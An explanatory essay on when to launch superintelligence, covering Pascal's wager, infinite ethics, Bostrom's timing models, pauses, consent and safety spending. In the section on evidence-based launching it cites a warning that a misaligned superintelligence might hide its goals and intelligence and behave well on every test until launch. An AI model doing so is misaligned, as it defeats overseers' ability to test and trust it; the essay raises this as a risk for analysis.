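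For a government or a large AI company, the paradox arises mainly from the small chance that a successful launch turns out extremely well. Suppose a successful launch normally gives people 1,400 years of life, but has a one-in-a-million chance of giving them a trillion. Without a launch, they live another 40 years. The table shows how much of the value of success comes from the rare outcome, and how that outcome changes the cutoff for acceptable risk.

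| How years count | Share of value from the rare outcome | Cutoff without it | Cutoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.996% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 78% | 93% | 98.4% |
| Bostrom's bounded formula | 0.0001% | 85% | 85% |

Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% would prefer launching to never launching in every row, so the rare outcome wouldn't affect whether she launched, but it could affect which design she chose. Suppose one design has an 80% chance of success, and another has a 40% chance but triples the chance, given success, of living a trillion years. If every year counts equally, the riskier design is about 50% better. With a curvature of 0.26, it is still 28% better. On the bounded formula, it is half as good as the safer one. The safer design is also better under Buffon's threshold, but not under Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, because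 a chance of one in a million is far above it.

Extreme failures can distort the choice in the same way. A one-in-a-million chance that a launch leads to a trillion years of misery could outweigh all the likely benefits, unless there is a limit to how bad a life can be. If lives can be good or bad without limit, and probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get more extreme, the expected value of launching may be undefined, in which case it can't support either an earlier or a later launch.

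## What follows if some outcomes have infinite value?

Every prize in the St Petersburg gamble and the devil's trades is finite. A life or a civilisation that never ended, if physics allows one, could have infinite value. Expected-value reasoning then fails in a different way, because almost every option comes out equally good. The best-known example is Pascal's argument for betting on God's existence.

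### Pascal's wager

Pascal thought reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out his argument in a table like this one, where p is the probability that God exists and a, b and c are any finite values.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
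| Wager for God | ∞ | a | ∞ |
| Wager against God | b | c | Finite |

Pascal's wager relies on the rule that ∞ stays ∞ when a finite number is added to it or when it is multiplied by a positive number. If p is the probability that God exists and a is the finite utility of wagering for God if he doesn't, then wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞, even if p is one in a trillion. Wagering against God has only a finite expected utility, so it is the worse bet unless p is zero.

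The same reasoning seems to justify launching superintelligence. If a successful launch might let people live for ever, and nothing else could, then launching has infinite expected value, and any risk of catastrophe short of certainty would be worth taking.

### Any chance of infinity is as good as any other

Hájek objects that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. If you toss a coin and wager for God only on heads, your expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus something finite, which is still ∞. Someone who ignores the argument also has some chance of ending up a believer, so ignoring it has infinite expected utility too.

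The table below applies this to superintelligence, assuming that a successful launch brings endless life. As in an earlier example from Bostrom's model, an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, research cuts that risk by 10% a year, and 2.5% of people die each year until launch. The last two chances are invented.

| Policy | Chance that someone alive today lives for ever | Expected years of life |
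|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 50% | ∞ |
| Launch in nine years | 64% | ∞ |
| Never launch, and rely on ordinary medicine | 1% | ∞ |
| Never launch, and ban medical research | One in a million | ∞ |

If expected lifespan is infinite under every policy, it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Bostrom avoids this problem by limiting his paper to "mundane" considerations and leaving out "arcane" ones, including infinite ethics. Without that limit, he notes, expected lifespan "may be infinite both with and without AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If so, his 97% cutoff for acceptable risk would no longer follow, because it comes from comparing an expected 1,400 years of life with AGI to 40 years without it.

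Expected lifespan can be infinite even if nobody is immortal. Suppose ordinary medicine keeps improving, so that a person's yearly risk of death after t years is 1/(40 + t). The risk starts at 2.5% and falls to about 0.7% after a century. Half of people would die within 40 years and everyone would die eventually, but the expected lifespan would be infinite.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends Pascal by arguing that if the coin lands tails, you are back where you started. If tossing it was rational before, it is rational again, and sooner or later it will land heads. But some random methods may never lead you to wager for God, even if you keep using them. If you roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and wager only when you roll a 1, the chance that you ever wager is one half. Similarly, a government whose yearly chance of launching shrank in the same way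 might never launch, although its policy would have infinite expected value every year.

### Rival infinities

Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that an imam could use Pascal's argument equally well. Inventing more rivals is easy. James Cargile proposed, for every real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else. The rival could even be an inanimate machine that gives people infinite pleasure whatever they believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggests.

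People might also live forever without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine, by copying their minds into computers, or in an afterlife. And a superintelligence might keep people alive in endless misery, which counts against launching one. If a launch could lead to either infinite good or infinite harm, its expected value contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

If every positive probability of ∞ gives the same result, it makes no difference to the calculation that one route to ∞ is more probable than another. Pascal's defenders often answer that some gods are more probable than others, because they have a long tradition behind them or because the hypothesis is simpler. A supporter of launching could say that superintelligence is a far more probable route to endless life than ordinary medicine. Either claim may be true, but the result would be the same.

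Doubting that infinite value makes sense is not enough either. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that Pascal set up the problem correctly still has to multiply that chance by ∞. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

### Extinction as an infinite loss

Pascal's reasoning can also support a ban on AI. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (Leben 2020) first sets out the argument that AI might plausibly destroy humanity, that this would be an infinite loss, and that no finite benefit could outweigh it. The word "plausibly" is meant to exclude far-fetched fears, such as the claim that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Hájek and Jackson cite the essay as an argument against pursuing AI.

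But Leben ultimately concludes that creating AI is the better choice. He finds it plausible that humanity could also die out because it did not build AI, if only a superintelligence could protect it from some other threat. He argues that the two infinite losses cancel out, which leaves only the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease.

This last step doesn't work. If both options have an expected value of −∞, adding finite benefits to one still leaves −∞, so the options remain tied. To break the tie, Leben needs a kind of infinity that finite amounts can change. But with that kind of infinity, a 10% chance of extinction is infinitely worse than a 9% chance. The finite benefits would make a difference only if extinction were exactly as likely with AI as without it.

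It is also unclear whether extinction would be an infinite loss, because that depends on whether humanity could otherwise have an infinitely valuable future.

### When the universe already contains infinite value

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) raises a problem that doesn't depend on anyone living for ever. Some mainstream cosmological theories imply that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. We could reach only a finite part of such a universe, but the rest would still count towards its total value.

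If there were an endless row of planets with one person on each, and every life were worth 1 unit, the total value would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ∞. If every life then became twice as good, everyone would be better off, but the total would be 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which is still ∞.

A smaller improvement has no effect on the total either. If a superintelligence gave 8 billion people 1,400 more years each, it would add about 11 trillion years of life, but the total would still be infinite. It would also still be infinite if a catastrophe killed them all. Someone who judges actions only by total value would therefore have no reason to prefer one launch date to another, or to prevent extinction. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. If the universe also contains infinitely many bad lives, the total may be undefined, so it still couldn't be used to compare actions.

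Adding everything up and comparing the totals seems to be the wrong method when the totals are infinite. Few people would conclude instead that nothing matters. Philosophers and economists have proposed several replacements, which lead to different conclusions about when to launch.

### Ranking by probability, and relative utilities

George Schlesinger proposed the simplest fix to Pascal's wager. His rule is that when several options offer a chance of the same infinite good, we should choose the one with the highest chance. Under this rule, wagering for God is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to, and launching superintelligence in nine years is better than launching it now.

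If success has infinite value for someone alive today, the best launch date in Bostrom's example is about 9.1 years away, compared with 9.4 years when success brings 1,400 years of life. The dates are close because most of the value already depended on living until a successful launch. If humanity's endless future is what matters instead, the rule favours a longer wait, because ordinary deaths don't reduce the chance of reaching that future.

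Following Schlesinger's rule would be reckless, however, because it would require everyone now alive to accept a lifetime of poverty to raise the chance of endless life by one in a trillion. The rule also doesn't explain why probability should matter when the expected utilities are equal.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, defines infinite value by what people would choose. He replaces utilities with ratios that measure how good one outcome is relative to another, starting from some worse outcome. For example, with immediate death as the starting point, endless life is infinitely better than an ordinary life if you would give up a guaranteed ordinary life for any chance of endless life, however small, with immediate death otherwise. Few people would make that trade at odds of one in a trillion, which suggests that few value endless life infinitely.

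Bartha scores every outcome relative to the best one. If endless life has infinite value, it scores 1 and every ordinary life scores 0. Launching superintelligence now scores 0.5, launching in nine years scores 0.64, and tossing a coin between launching in nine years and dying immediately scores 0.32. Each score equals the probability of endless life, so Bartha's advice on timing is the same as Schlesinger's. But Bartha derives it from the standard axioms of expected utility theory, leaving out continuity, which infinite value violates.

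Ordinary lives can differ in value even though they all score 0 relative to endless life. We can compare them by changing the standard. Relative to a life of 40 more years, a life of 60 more years scores 1.5 if every year counts equally. Two launch dates that give the same chance of endless life tie relative to endless life, even if one brings much better lives for those who die before the launch. Bartha refines his test to handle such ties.

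### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Another repair is to use a number system in which infinities can differ in size. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers and follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. He represents an endless sum by its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, these are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the infinite number they represent ω. The table gives his totals for four endless futures and how much each would lose if it started a year later and the first year contained nothing of value.

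| Value in each year | Total | Loss from starting a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | ω | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, … | 2ω | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 | ω |
| 1, 2, 4, … | 2^ω − 1 | About half the total |

If the total value is ω, doubling the value of every life raises it to 2ω, and improving a single life by one unit raises it to ω + 1. Probabilities also matter, because a 64% chance of ω is worth 0.64ω.

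The best time to launch depends on how value grows afterward. Suppose success brings one unit of value a year forever, an infinite total written as ω, and nothing else counts. A year's delay loses one unit, but raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.01ω in expected value, which is infinitely more. So if each year of research makes a launch even slightly safer, it's always better to wait another year, and a developer who follows this reasoning never launches. A risk of extinction from other causes would be a reason to stop waiting. If that risk were 0.1% a year until a successful launch removed it, the best launch date in Bostrom's example would be about 38 years away.

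If value instead grew by 2% a year for ever, each year of delay would lose about 2% of the infinite total. Waiting would be worthwhile only while each further year raised the chance of success by more than 2% of its current level. Without other risks, the best date would be about 11 years away. If known physics is right, growth at a constant percentage can't go on for ever, so this calculation is less relevant.

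Using hyperreal numbers doesn't prevent reckless choices. Ord values the St Petersburg gamble at roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. A one-in-a-trillion chance of endless life is therefore infinitely better than playing the game. The gamble's value also depends on how it is calculated. Ord goes through the possible prizes in order of size, but adding the contribution of each toss instead would give ω.

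Some sums have no clear answer. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The total is infinitely good in some versions of the hyperreal numbers and infinitely bad in others. Ord treats its sign as indeterminate. A future that alternated between ever better and ever worse centuries could have the same problem.

The surreal numbers also distinguish larger infinities from smaller ones. Both systems allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. If someone has a 1/ω probability of living ω years, that prospect is worth one year. Hájek and Jackson report Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio's finding that, under surreal numbers, wagering for God outright is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, but it doesn't follow that everyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should wager.

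Pascal would have had a religious objection to these number systems. He thought nothing could be better than salvation, but if salvation has value ω, an outcome with value ω + 1 is better. This objection doesn't apply to superintelligence, because nobody needs to claim that its benefits would be the best thing possible.

### Comparing endless futures step by step

Economists often compare two endless futures without assigning a total value to either. Under the overtaking criterion, one future is better than another if its running total of value stays higher from some date onwards.

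Suppose life is now worth 1 unit a year. Launching superintelligence today would raise this to 2 for ever, while launching it in ten years would raise it to 3 for ever because people would plan the launch better. After t years, launching today has produced 2t units, and waiting has produced 10 + 3(t − 10), or 3t − 20. Waiting takes the lead after 20 years and keeps it, so it is better. By the same reasoning, any permanent improvement, however slight, justifies any finite delay. But if waiting brought no lasting benefit, and the later launch also raised the value to 2, launching today would stay 10 units ahead for ever, so it would be better.

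The overtaking criterion leaves some pairs of futures unranked. If one future has yearly values of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another has 0, 1, 0, 1, the first has a higher total after every odd year, but the totals are equal after every even year. Ord's method gives the same rankings as overtaking if we accept only the rankings that hold in every version of the hyperreal numbers.

For an infinite universe, we can make the same comparison in space by adding up the value inside a sphere around the Earth as the sphere grows. If a launch affects only planets within a billion light years, the difference it makes to the total stops changing once the sphere contains them all. The 11 trillion extra years of life then count in full, even though the universe contains infinite value elsewhere.

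Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many repairs let us ignore the rest of an infinite universe if we can affect only a finite part of it. This is the most useful result for deciding when to launch, because it restores the finite calculations. But it doesn't cover the small chance that our actions have infinite effects, which they say creates substantial unresolved problems.

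Adding up value within a growing sphere can also give different answers depending on where the sphere starts. Suppose an endless row of planets has a happy person on every planet to the left of a boundary and an equally unhappy person on every planet to the right. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, the lives balance when the sphere starts at the boundary. The total settles at about +20 if the sphere starts ten planets to the left, and at about −20 if it starts ten planets to the right. Ord notes that physical space has no privileged centre, and that relativity creates further difficulties. Wilkinson (2021) argues that such methods can, with modification, give plausible comparisons in the cases we care about most.

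### Why no method does everything

Two principles for comparing endless futures seem hard to reject. Equal treatment means that it doesn't matter which generation enjoys which level of welfare. Under the Pareto principle, a future is better if some generations gain and none lose.

The two principles conflict if equal treatment allows us to rearrange infinitely many generations. Suppose generations 1, 3, 5 and so on flourish while all the others struggle. If superintelligence makes generation 2 flourish too, the new future is better by the Pareto principle. But both futures contain infinitely many flourishing generations and infinitely many struggling ones, so we can turn the first into the second by rearranging generations. Equal treatment therefore implies that they are equally good.

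A weaker form of equal treatment, which applies only when finitely many generations are rearranged, is compatible with the Pareto principle. The overtaking criterion and Ord's method satisfy both. However, the economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking can satisfy both and also be continuous. Continuity roughly means that a tiny change to every generation's welfare never reverses a clear preference.

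Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that dropping continuity isn't enough if we score each future with a real number. They constructed a family of futures, one for each real number between 0 and 1, in which the two principles require a separate gap on the number line for every member. The number line has room for infinitely many separate gaps, but fewer than there are real numbers between 0 and 1. Hyperreal numbers avoid this result because they have room for more gaps.

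Even without scores, a complete ranking is unattainable in practice. Ord cites work by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey showing that any ranking that satisfies both principles either leaves some futures unranked or requires the axiom of choice. This axiom of set theory can guarantee that a complete ranking exists without providing a way to write it down, so a government could never consult one.

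Amanda Askell found a similar conflict in her 2018 thesis, which applies the Pareto principle to people instead of generations. If a world is better whenever some people in it gain and none lose, and if it doesn't matter which people have which lives, then a great many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither world is better and they aren't equally good.

Whether delaying a launch makes things worse can depend on whether we apply the Pareto principle to dates or to people. Suppose the value of a launch would grow as 1, 2, 3 and so on each year. Delaying it by a year changes the sequence to 0, 1, 2 and so on, so every year is one unit worse. But if the same future people live exactly the same lives a year later, none of them is worse off, although some people alive today would die waiting.

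Anyone who satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's, acts as if every outcome had a finite value. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* argues that we therefore don't need new mathematics for infinite values. But Savage's axioms also put an upper limit on utility. Ord thinks it is premature to accept such a limit just to avoid infinities, because it changes how we should choose even when every outcome is finite.

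## Would people alive today gain from having superintelligence sooner or later?

Most of the difficulties with infinite value disappear if we consider only people alive today and assume that a successful launch would give them long but finite lives. We can then ask which launch date would be best for them. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safer, but about 62 million people die during that year.

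### When waiting stops paying

Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year. For simplicity, this example leaves out the value of the years before launch and covers only a person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

If the risk is now 50%, waiting a year loses her 2.5% of her 50% chance of a good outcome, or 1.25 percentage points. It also removes a tenth of the risk, which gains her 5 points, so she should wait. As the risk falls, each year of waiting removes less of it, and she has a better chance to lose by dying early. At a risk of 20%, a year's delay loses her 2.5% of 80% and gains her 10% of 20%. Both are 2 points, so she should launch then.

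In general, let m be the yearly death rate before launch, r the rate at which research reduces the risk, and p the risk itself. Her chance of reaching a successful launch after t years is e^(−mt) × (1 − p). It stops rising when r × p = m × (1 − p), which gives

p = m/(m + r).

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of living to a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 62% |
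| 9 | 19% | 64% |
| 15 | 10% | 62% |
| 30 | 2% | 46% |

The best launch date is about nine years from now, but any date between five and fifteen years away is nearly as good. People who agree on the inputs therefore have little reason to argue over a year or two. Waiting thirty years is worse than launching today, even though the launch would be almost safe by then.

Binder applied a similar rule to the survival of humanity, rather than of one person, in a 2021 model that Bostrom cites. Here m is the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out. If that chance is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, which gives the 38-year wait mentioned earlier. Humanity should eventually attempt the launch however dangerous it is, because a constant yearly risk of extinction would otherwise wipe everyone out sooner or later.

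Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before launch and their small risk of death after it. If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, people should launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With the same inputs, this threshold is 18.6% and the wait is 9.4 years.

### Fast and slow safety research

The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for different rates of safety progress. The second column follows from his formula.

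| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is better for people alive today if safety research is either very fast or very slow. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk. If research is so slow that a year of work removes only a hundredth of the risk, people lose more by dying before the launch than they gain from the extra safety. The formula gives the longest waits for rates of progress in between, but with a starting risk of 50%, the wait is never more than about ten years.

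A short wait can therefore mean either that the launch is safe or that nobody can make it much safer. If research cuts the risk by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model is after about nine years, when the launch has a 32% chance of killing everyone. Never launching is best in the model only if research achieves nothing and the risk is above 97%, the cutoff in the simpler choice between launching now and never launching.

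### Why a bigger prize hardly changes the date

In that simpler choice, the acceptable risk approaches 100% as the benefits grow. Choosing a launch date is different because someone who waits still has a chance at the same benefits. If life after a successful launch were infinitely good, Bostrom's formula would reduce to the simple rule above, m₀/(m₀ + r), so infinite benefits would bring the launch forward by only a few months.

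In this example, someone who believes that the benefits have no upper limit should therefore still wait about nine years. The size of the benefits affects the best launch date mainly through how they compare with the value of the years before launch, and 1,400 years of life already far outweigh those. The size matters more to people who discount the future, as explained earlier, but even at a discount rate of 3% they should wait about 3.6 years if life after launch would be infinitely good.

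Caution about gambling with one's life lengthens the wait, though not by much in most cases. With a curvature of 0.26, 3% discounting and life twice as good after success, Bostrom finds that the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50%. If it starts at 20%, a cautious person would wait about a year instead of launching at once. But caution doesn't guarantee a safe launch. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the cautious person launches after 32 years, when the risk is still 58%.

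### Arrive quickly, then pause

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

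In his first scenario, the system already exists. Research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 35% after the first four months and 26% a year later, but it would take another five years to reach 20%. The best pause for that starting risk is 1.3 years, compared with less than four months if the risk starts at 5% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

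Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose how soon the system arrives. Suppose it would normally take ten years, during which research cuts a 50% risk by 5% a year. The best plan would be to get the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. This result explains his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though nobody could actually skip ten years of development.

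The advice depends on the pause. The next table uses Bostrom's rates of safety progress and the same measure as the first example, which is the chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch.

| Plan | Risk at launch | Chance of living to a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| System arrives now, no pause | 50% | 50% |
| System arrives now, 1.3-year pause | 26% | 72% |
| System arrives in ten years, no pause | 30% | 55% |
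| System arrives in ten years, 1.3-year pause | 16% | 64% |

Of the four plans, hurrying and then pausing is the best and hurrying without a pause is the worst. A developer who speeds up now and promises to stop later is asking everyone else to trust that promise. Bostrom notes that a leading company can pause on its own only while it stays ahead, and that any lead is now only months long.

The advice also depends on the burst of safety progress, which he supports with an argument but no measurements. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system than from earlier ones, there would be less reason to rush towards it.

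Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or never end. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast afterward. He adds that calling for a pause could do some good even if nobody pauses, such as by attracting money for safety research.

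### Launching on evidence instead of a date

The models so far assume that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk.

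Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 80% or 5%, an average of 42.5%. If the system passes one test, the probability that its risk is 80% drops to 17%, and the average risk drops to 18%. If it fails, that probability rises to 94%, and the average risk rises to 76%. Under the simple rule, which has a 20% threshold, the developer would launch after a pass and wait after a failure. But a pass would barely help the developer tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

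Testing can make the launch later or earlier. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after the system arrives and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises by about 3% in both cases. The gains would be larger if the tests were more sensitive, or if researchers also learned from them what to fix.

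These results assume that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) might hide both its goals and its intelligence. He cites growing evidence that current systems are starting to show the awareness this would require. If a dangerous system could recognise every test and behave well until launch, it would pass as often as a safe one, and developers would learn nothing from the result.

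### The old, the sick and the poor

The average death rate is 2.5%, but the rate varies widely between people. The simple rule gives the following dates for people with different life expectancies, again assuming a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Years she can expect to live without a launch | Highest risk at which she would launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 12 years |
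| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 20 | 32% | 4 years |
| 10 | 49% | 3 months |
| 5 | 65% | None |

Any single launch date will be too late for some people and too early for others. The table understates this conflict between young and old because it is based on a constant yearly risk of death for each person. A healthy 20-year-old faces very little risk for decades, so she could wait much longer than 12 years and still expect to be alive.

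Many people think policy should give extra weight to those who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. People in poor countries also have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries, because their much lower life expectancy outweighs the effect of their younger populations.

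It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, because they have already had more life. Bostrom replies with a case in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, since both would otherwise live equally long. This suggests that priority should depend on how long a person's whole life will be, rather than on how much of it has passed. On that measure, giving priority to the worse off also tends to favour an earlier launch in rich countries, where young people can expect to live longer in total than most of today's old people. Bostrom finds the effect unclear in poor countries, where many children die.

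People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

The argument about the poor assumes that the benefits reach them. Under the simple rule, a delay in reaching them would not change their preferred launch date, because the delay would make every launch date less valuable by the same proportion. But someone who expected never to receive the treatments or any other benefit would have no reason to accept any risk. Bostrom leaves aside which countries and companies would gain most.

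An advance in ordinary medicine could change the date more than any of these considerations. If it cut the death rate from 2.5% to 0.25% a year, the acceptable risk under the simple rule would fall from 19% to about 2%, and the wait would lengthen from nine years to about 29. Bostrom points out that a longer delay would make sense as soon as people were confident that such treatments were coming, even before they arrived. He models this case but doesn't estimate how likely it is. But AI systems just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, which would be a reason to shorten the pause.

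### What the calculation leaves out

Haggstrom finds Bostrom's position abhorrent, partly because the paper ignores future generations. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility by saying he only calculated what one moral view implies. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered. He treats it as one possible part of a more complex ethics, or one group in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. When a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

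Even a calculation limited to people alive today should arguably include their wish for humanity to survive them. One participant in the discussion doubted that this wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change far beyond their citizens' lifetimes.

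We can add such a wish to the simple rule. Suppose that AI is the only threat to humanity, and that a woman cares as much about humanity's survival as about her own chance of a very long life. In the example with a 50% starting risk, she would wait about 17 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 9%. If she cared half as much about humanity's survival, she would wait about 13 years. Both changes are substantial, but much smaller than the effect of counting everyone who might ever live.

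Some outcomes could also be worse than death. The commentary *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* names this as one of the paper's main weaknesses, and suggests a permanent victory for one's political enemies as an example many people could easily imagine. If a failed launch would be as bad for people as a successful one would be good, then under the simple rule the acceptable risk would halve to about 10% and the wait would lengthen to about 16 years. A failed launch could also be less bad than Bostrom assumes. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher risk of misalignment.

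Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the remaining 3%. A critic in the discussion argued that almost everyone would find the second outcome monstrous. Yet it is arguably better than the first, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue. At a more moderate risk of 19%, launching is equivalent, in the model, to killing about one person in five for the benefit of the rest.

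One reply is that the model only measures life expectancy, and a policy can raise life expectancy without being acceptable. The second deal also involves deliberate killing and greatly benefits a few people at the expense of the others, whereas a launch gives everyone the same fate and everyone hopes it will succeed. These replies leave the arithmetic intact, but they also imply that life expectancy alone can't determine whether a policy is acceptable.

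### Who gets to accept the risk?

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that people would give it. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is his guess, but it fits the Pew survey in which most American adults didn't want treatments that would let them live to 120.

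Bostrom answered a similar objection in the discussion by arguing that a patient who makes the final decision can still want someone to analyse the options first, and that the analysis doesn't depend on who decides. He also expects that the process that decides the timing won't be fully legitimate, so the people involved will still need to know whether to push for an earlier or later date.

This answers the charge that the calculation is pointless without consent, but not Haggstrom's main point. A person may refuse an operation that would probably save her life. Even if a launch raised everyone's life expectancy, those who didn't want to take the risk would still have a complaint against the people who imposed it. A majority vote only partly solves the problem, because the minority would face the same danger as everyone else. Banning superintelligence would also harm people who never agreed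 to the ban, including patients who might otherwise have lived.

### Would a pause harm people now alive?

Some participants in the discussion went further than Bostrom and argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying cures. In their view, we should reject a morality that counts every possible future person, because it makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing.

An opponent replied that delaying a cure is different from causing harm. A cancer patient can sue the factory that gave her the disease, but not a scientist who would have found the cure but retired a year too early. The response was that a government enforcing a pause is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head than like the retired scientist.

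People who might die waiting for superintelligence might also be killed by its launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, a one-year pause would, in expectation, deprive about 100 million of the world's 8 billion people of a successful launch and save about 400 million. If the risk starts at 5%, the pause would deprive about 190 million and save 40 million. Someone who says that a pause would on balance harm people alive today is therefore assuming either that the risk is fairly low or that a pause would do little to reduce it.

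Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, either estimate implies an immediate launch. If research could cut it by 50% a year, a 5% risk would justify waiting about seven months.

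Misjudging the risk in either direction lowers people's chance of a successful launch. A developer who launches at once because he thinks the risk is 5%, when it is really 50%, gives them a 50% chance instead of 64%. One who waits nine years because he thinks the risk is 50%, when it is really 5%, gives them 78% instead of 95%. On this measure, neither launching at once nor waiting is obviously the cautious choice when the risk is unknown, though only launching too early makes extinction more likely.

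### Paying for safety

More money for safety research could benefit both people who want an earlier launch and people who want a safer one. If it doubled the pace of research, so that the risk fell by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best wait in the main example would fall from nine years to about seven. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%, and the chance of living to a successful launch would rise from 64% to 75%.

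Jones asks how much Americans should pay to avoid a risk of death. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than yearly output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

His model weighs the consumption people give up against the lives the money might save, without counting future generations. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8% of output every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of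 output. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

The baseline figure for safety spending, 15.8% of output, looks much too high. Spending that much for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one.

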